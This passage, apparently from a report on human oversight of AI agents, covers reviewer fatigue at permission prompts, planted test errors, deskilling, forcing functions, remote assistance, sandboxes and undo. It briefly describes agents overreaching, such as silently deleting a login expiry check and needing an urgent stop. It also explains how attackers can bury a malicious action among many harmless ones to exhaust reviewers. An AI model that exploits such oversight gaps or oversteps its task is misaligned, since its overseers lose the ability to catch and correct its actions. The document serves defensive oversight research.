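Suppose 100 of an agent's actions in a day might deserve review, and the guard sends the most suspicious ones to a reviewer who can handle 25. The values in the table's second column are invented. Those in the third are calculated with Turan's formula, assuming harmful requests arrive at random times.

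| Requests sent to the reviewer | Share of all harmful actions among them | Reviewer's average catch rate | Share of all harmful actions caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 40 | 80% | 94% | 75% |
| 60 | 90% | 79% | 71% |
| 100 | 100% | 56% | 56% |

Going from 20 requests to 40 helps because the reviewer catches actions that the guard would have let run. Beyond 40, the additional requests use up attention the reviewer needs for the more suspicious ones.

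Turan found the same rise and fall with 125 sample actions, most of them deliberately difficult. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best policy was to ask about 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

Turan's finding comes from a model, not from data on people, and it follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse as requests pile up. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. But *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a study of airport baggage screeners, found no decline over 60 minutes of simulated screening, whether or not the screeners took breaks. If reviewers don't get worse, asking about more actions takes more time but doesn't reduce protection.

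Real reviewers also miss many harmful actions from the start. Suppose they catch 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5% in the next 50, roughly the early and late rates in Anthropic's experiment. Over all 100 requests, they catch 11%. A guard that cuts the requests to 50 improves on this only if those 50 include at least 65% of the harmful actions. Anthropic's two-stage model reviewer exceeded that threshold in the company's own tests, where it flagged 83% of overreach. On the vague tasks in AmPermBench, it fell well short, flagging only about 30% of the harmful actions it reviewed.

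A stronger argument for asking less often is that people who get too many prompts turn them off. Of the 290 reports of mishandled files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. The alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

Attackers could also exploit a guard that asks for approval too often by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that asked for approval of 88% of routine actions let 40% of such attacks succeed after 50 harmless actions. A guard that asked for approval of 26% stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, each guard let about 80% of attacks through.

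The guard still has to choose the right requests for human review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Fixed rules block the dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when their instructions were ambiguous. Rules can identify the first case fairly well, but in the second the agent has to recognize that it might have misunderstood.

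### Planting errors to see who catches them

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many countries require airports to show them fake ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how a computer adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or other prohibited item to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, the system immediately reveals that it was fake, and the screener checks the bag again without it. The system also records every fake item that the screener misses.

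Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. The aim is to make threats less rare, since people miss rare targets more often, and to measure how well each screener finds them.

Airport screeners' scores on planted images help predict whether they will catch real prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

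However, the scores overstate how many real threats a screener would catch. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of those in the planted images. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may learn to recognize images they have seen before.

Scoring a reviewer fairly also requires many trials. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed an average of 125 planted images per screener for a rough comparison, and 214 to reach the reliability that experts recommend when a low score has consequences for the screener.

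It is less clear that planted errors make people better at finding real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. People then missed fewer rare targets but raised more false alarms.

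Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of checking images, using laboratory volunteers who looked for letters or blurred disks that stood in for tumors. In the first, two people checked every image, as a breast screening service in Australia does, and 4% of the images contained a target. In the second, one person checked each image, and the time saved went into checking planted images that always contained a target, which raised the share to 44%. The planted images increased both correct detections and false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless images, and advised against a clinical trial.

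In the threshold model of a reviewer, planted errors mainly make people more willing to raise an alarm. In breast screening, that means calling more healthy women back for tests. Refusing a harmless agent command usually delays work by a few minutes, so the same change could be worthwhile for permission prompts.

A company could routinely check its reviewers by planting dangerous commands in permission prompts, as Anthropic did in a single test with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, switch tasks or get more training.

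Measuring individual developers this way would be slow. If the software planted dangerous commands in 2.9% of prompts, the airport's rate, a developer would have to answer about 7,400 prompts to see 214 planted commands. That would take about 74 working days at 100 prompts a day, and nearly six years at five a day, which is plausible when a model approves most actions. The fewer requests a company sends its developers, the longer it takes to measure how well any one of them answers. Measuring a whole team is easier, because 200 planted prompts spread across the team would be enough to measure a catch rate near 14% to within about five percentage points.

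Planted errors have other drawbacks. They take up some of the attention they are meant to protect, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could use in performance reviews. A developer who knows the project may also recognize a planted command because it has nothing to do with the task. A faulty code change, such as one that removes the login check, would be a more realistic test, but somebody would have to make sure that it never reached customers.

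An easier method is to watch for changes in how people review, using records that already exist. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied reviewers of agents' pull requests. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, it rose for 65% and fell for 35%. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own trends alongside the defects found later. Reviewers should also approve more if the agents improve, so a rising approval rate alone doesn't show declining attention. The paper found signs of declining attention in reviewers' comments, but planted errors would test for it directly.

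### Practicing without the agent

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed, which is much like Bainbridge's advice. It was concerned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when something went wrong.

Pilots who rely on automation may lose the mental skills of flying before they lose the ability to handle the controls. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation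 was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

If developers are similar, those who no longer write code will forget how their own system works before they forget the programming language. A developer might still be able to read the four deleted lines in the login task but no longer know what those lines protected. Typing out routine code would not help much to maintain that knowledge, but tracking down a real bug without an agent probably would, because the developer has to work out how the parts of the system depend on each other.

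Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents regularly do the underlying work unaided, partly so that an organization always has someone who understands it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. The survey doesn't show how often they did so or whether it made them better reviewers.

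Practice takes time that the agent was supposed to save. If an agent fixes a bug in five minutes and a developer needs an hour, fixing one bug a week by hand adds 55 minutes of work. That time is easier to justify for somebody who approves changes to a payment system than for somebody who makes throwaway prototypes.

### Making approval harder

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make it harder to accept a machine's suggestion without thinking. In one design, people had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance (accepting the AI's wrong suggestions) more than explanations of the suggestions did.

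People disliked the designs that helped them most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others, some of whom may have needed the help most.

Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that giving people only part of an explanation reduced overreliance in tasks such as finding the shortest route and correcting spelling. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which AI recommendations biased judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias.

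*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to an agent's work. An AI wrote a plan and a draft for each of several writing tasks. Before they could review the draft, some of the 214 participants had to answer short questions about what the plan assumed, how the result would change if a key step were different, or both.

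The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two sets by asking its users could pick the wrong one. Combining the sets may have been useless or even harmful.

In the login task, the software might require the developer to state what the plan assumes about expired tokens before approving it. A developer who answers that the site will still reject them has a reason to look for that check in the diff and may notice that it was deleted. But the participants were reviewing drafts, and it is uncertain whether such questions would help people judge shell commands.

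Approving a change should take more effort than rejecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with help from an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Requiring reviewers to fill in a form to reject a change has the same drawback.

Requiring a written answer before every permission prompt would be impractical. At 20 seconds each, 100 answers take over half an hour, and people would soon start typing "fine" without thinking. Many experiments on this kind of forcing have used single decisions, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts for weeks. The students who reviewed apps kept noticing warnings better when the warnings' design changed, and changing the questions might help in the same way. It seems sensible to require written answers only for a few plans and actions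 that would be hard to reverse.

### Stopping safely and asking a question

Companies that run driverless taxis have largely avoided the problem of how quickly a person can take over. When a Waymo car's software can't determine something, such as whether a road is closed, it can send a request to a remote assistant. The assistant gives information or suggests a path, but the software keeps driving. The car can stop while it waits for an answer, so the assistant doesn't have to take the wheel within three seconds.

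One assistant can therefore help many cars. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that each car received help 2% to 4% of the time. If 20 cars each need help 3% of the time, independently of one another, two or more need it at once about 12% of the time. A car that has to wait will annoy its passengers and the drivers behind it, but the wait won't cause it to crash.

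The calculation fails when many cars need help for the same reason. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation. The backlog delayed answers, and stopped cars added to the congestion. A developer with ten agents could face a similar backlog if a service that all ten depend on goes down.

An agent that stops at a permission prompt also waits safely, but it usually asks a harder question. A remote assistant might have to say whether a lane is closed, which they can see on a camera. A developer at a permission prompt has to judge whether a command is right, based on information the agent collected. In the login task, "Should people with expired tokens still be able to log in?" would be a much better question than "Allow this edit?" because almost any developer could answer it correctly without reading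 the code. But the agent would have to notice that its fix changes who can log in, and the agents in *SWE-chat* rarely asked for clarification.

Some agent platforms let a reviewer do more than approve or reject an action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person edit a proposed tool call before it runs. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can change the details or add missing context. According to its system card, OpenAI's browser agent Operator varies its safeguards by risk. It asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. The requirement to watch still depends on the user paying attention throughout.

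### Making mistakes cheaper

A reviewer who misses an error has a second chance if the error stays contained or somebody can reverse it. Three common arrangements provide that second chance.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer gains | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | Fewer actions to review, because those inside it can do little damage | The agent causes harm through something the sandbox permits |
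| Undo | Hours or days to notice a mistake instead of seconds | Nobody can take back a leaked password or a sent email |
| Staged release | A faulty change reaches a few customers before it reaches everyone | The fault produces no visible symptoms |

Sandboxes probably save reviewers the most attention, since OpenAI's sandbox let more than nine in ten actions run without review. But a misconfiguration can remove the protection, as it did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. People also say they approve requests more readily when they think the agent is isolated, so for the requests they still review, a misconfigured sandbox could be worse than none.

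Undo is most useful when it covers everything the agent did. Restoring one file may not help if the agent also changed a database to match it. Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. The reviewer could then judge the result of a whole task and reject all of it without finding the first bad step. Reviewers also need a reliable way to stop the agent. Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw recommends running the kill switch separately from the agent so that the agent can't interfere with it. If Summer Yue had been able to reach such a switch from her phone, she wouldn't have had to run to her computer to stop her agent.

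In a staged release, a company might send a change to 1% of customers and watch for problems before releasing it to the rest. This works well for a change that crashes the login page. It would do little to catch the deleted expiry check, because customers could log in with either valid or expired tokens. Failed logins would fall, which might look like an improvement. The company would find the fault only if somebody tested an expired token or an attacker used one.

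Developers seem to value agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. More than half of the answers Wu and colleagues received about granting more autonomy called for such agents. A company that provides all three safeguards can let most actions run without review and save its reviewers' attention for those nobody can undo, such as paying an invoice, publishing a report or deleting the last backup.
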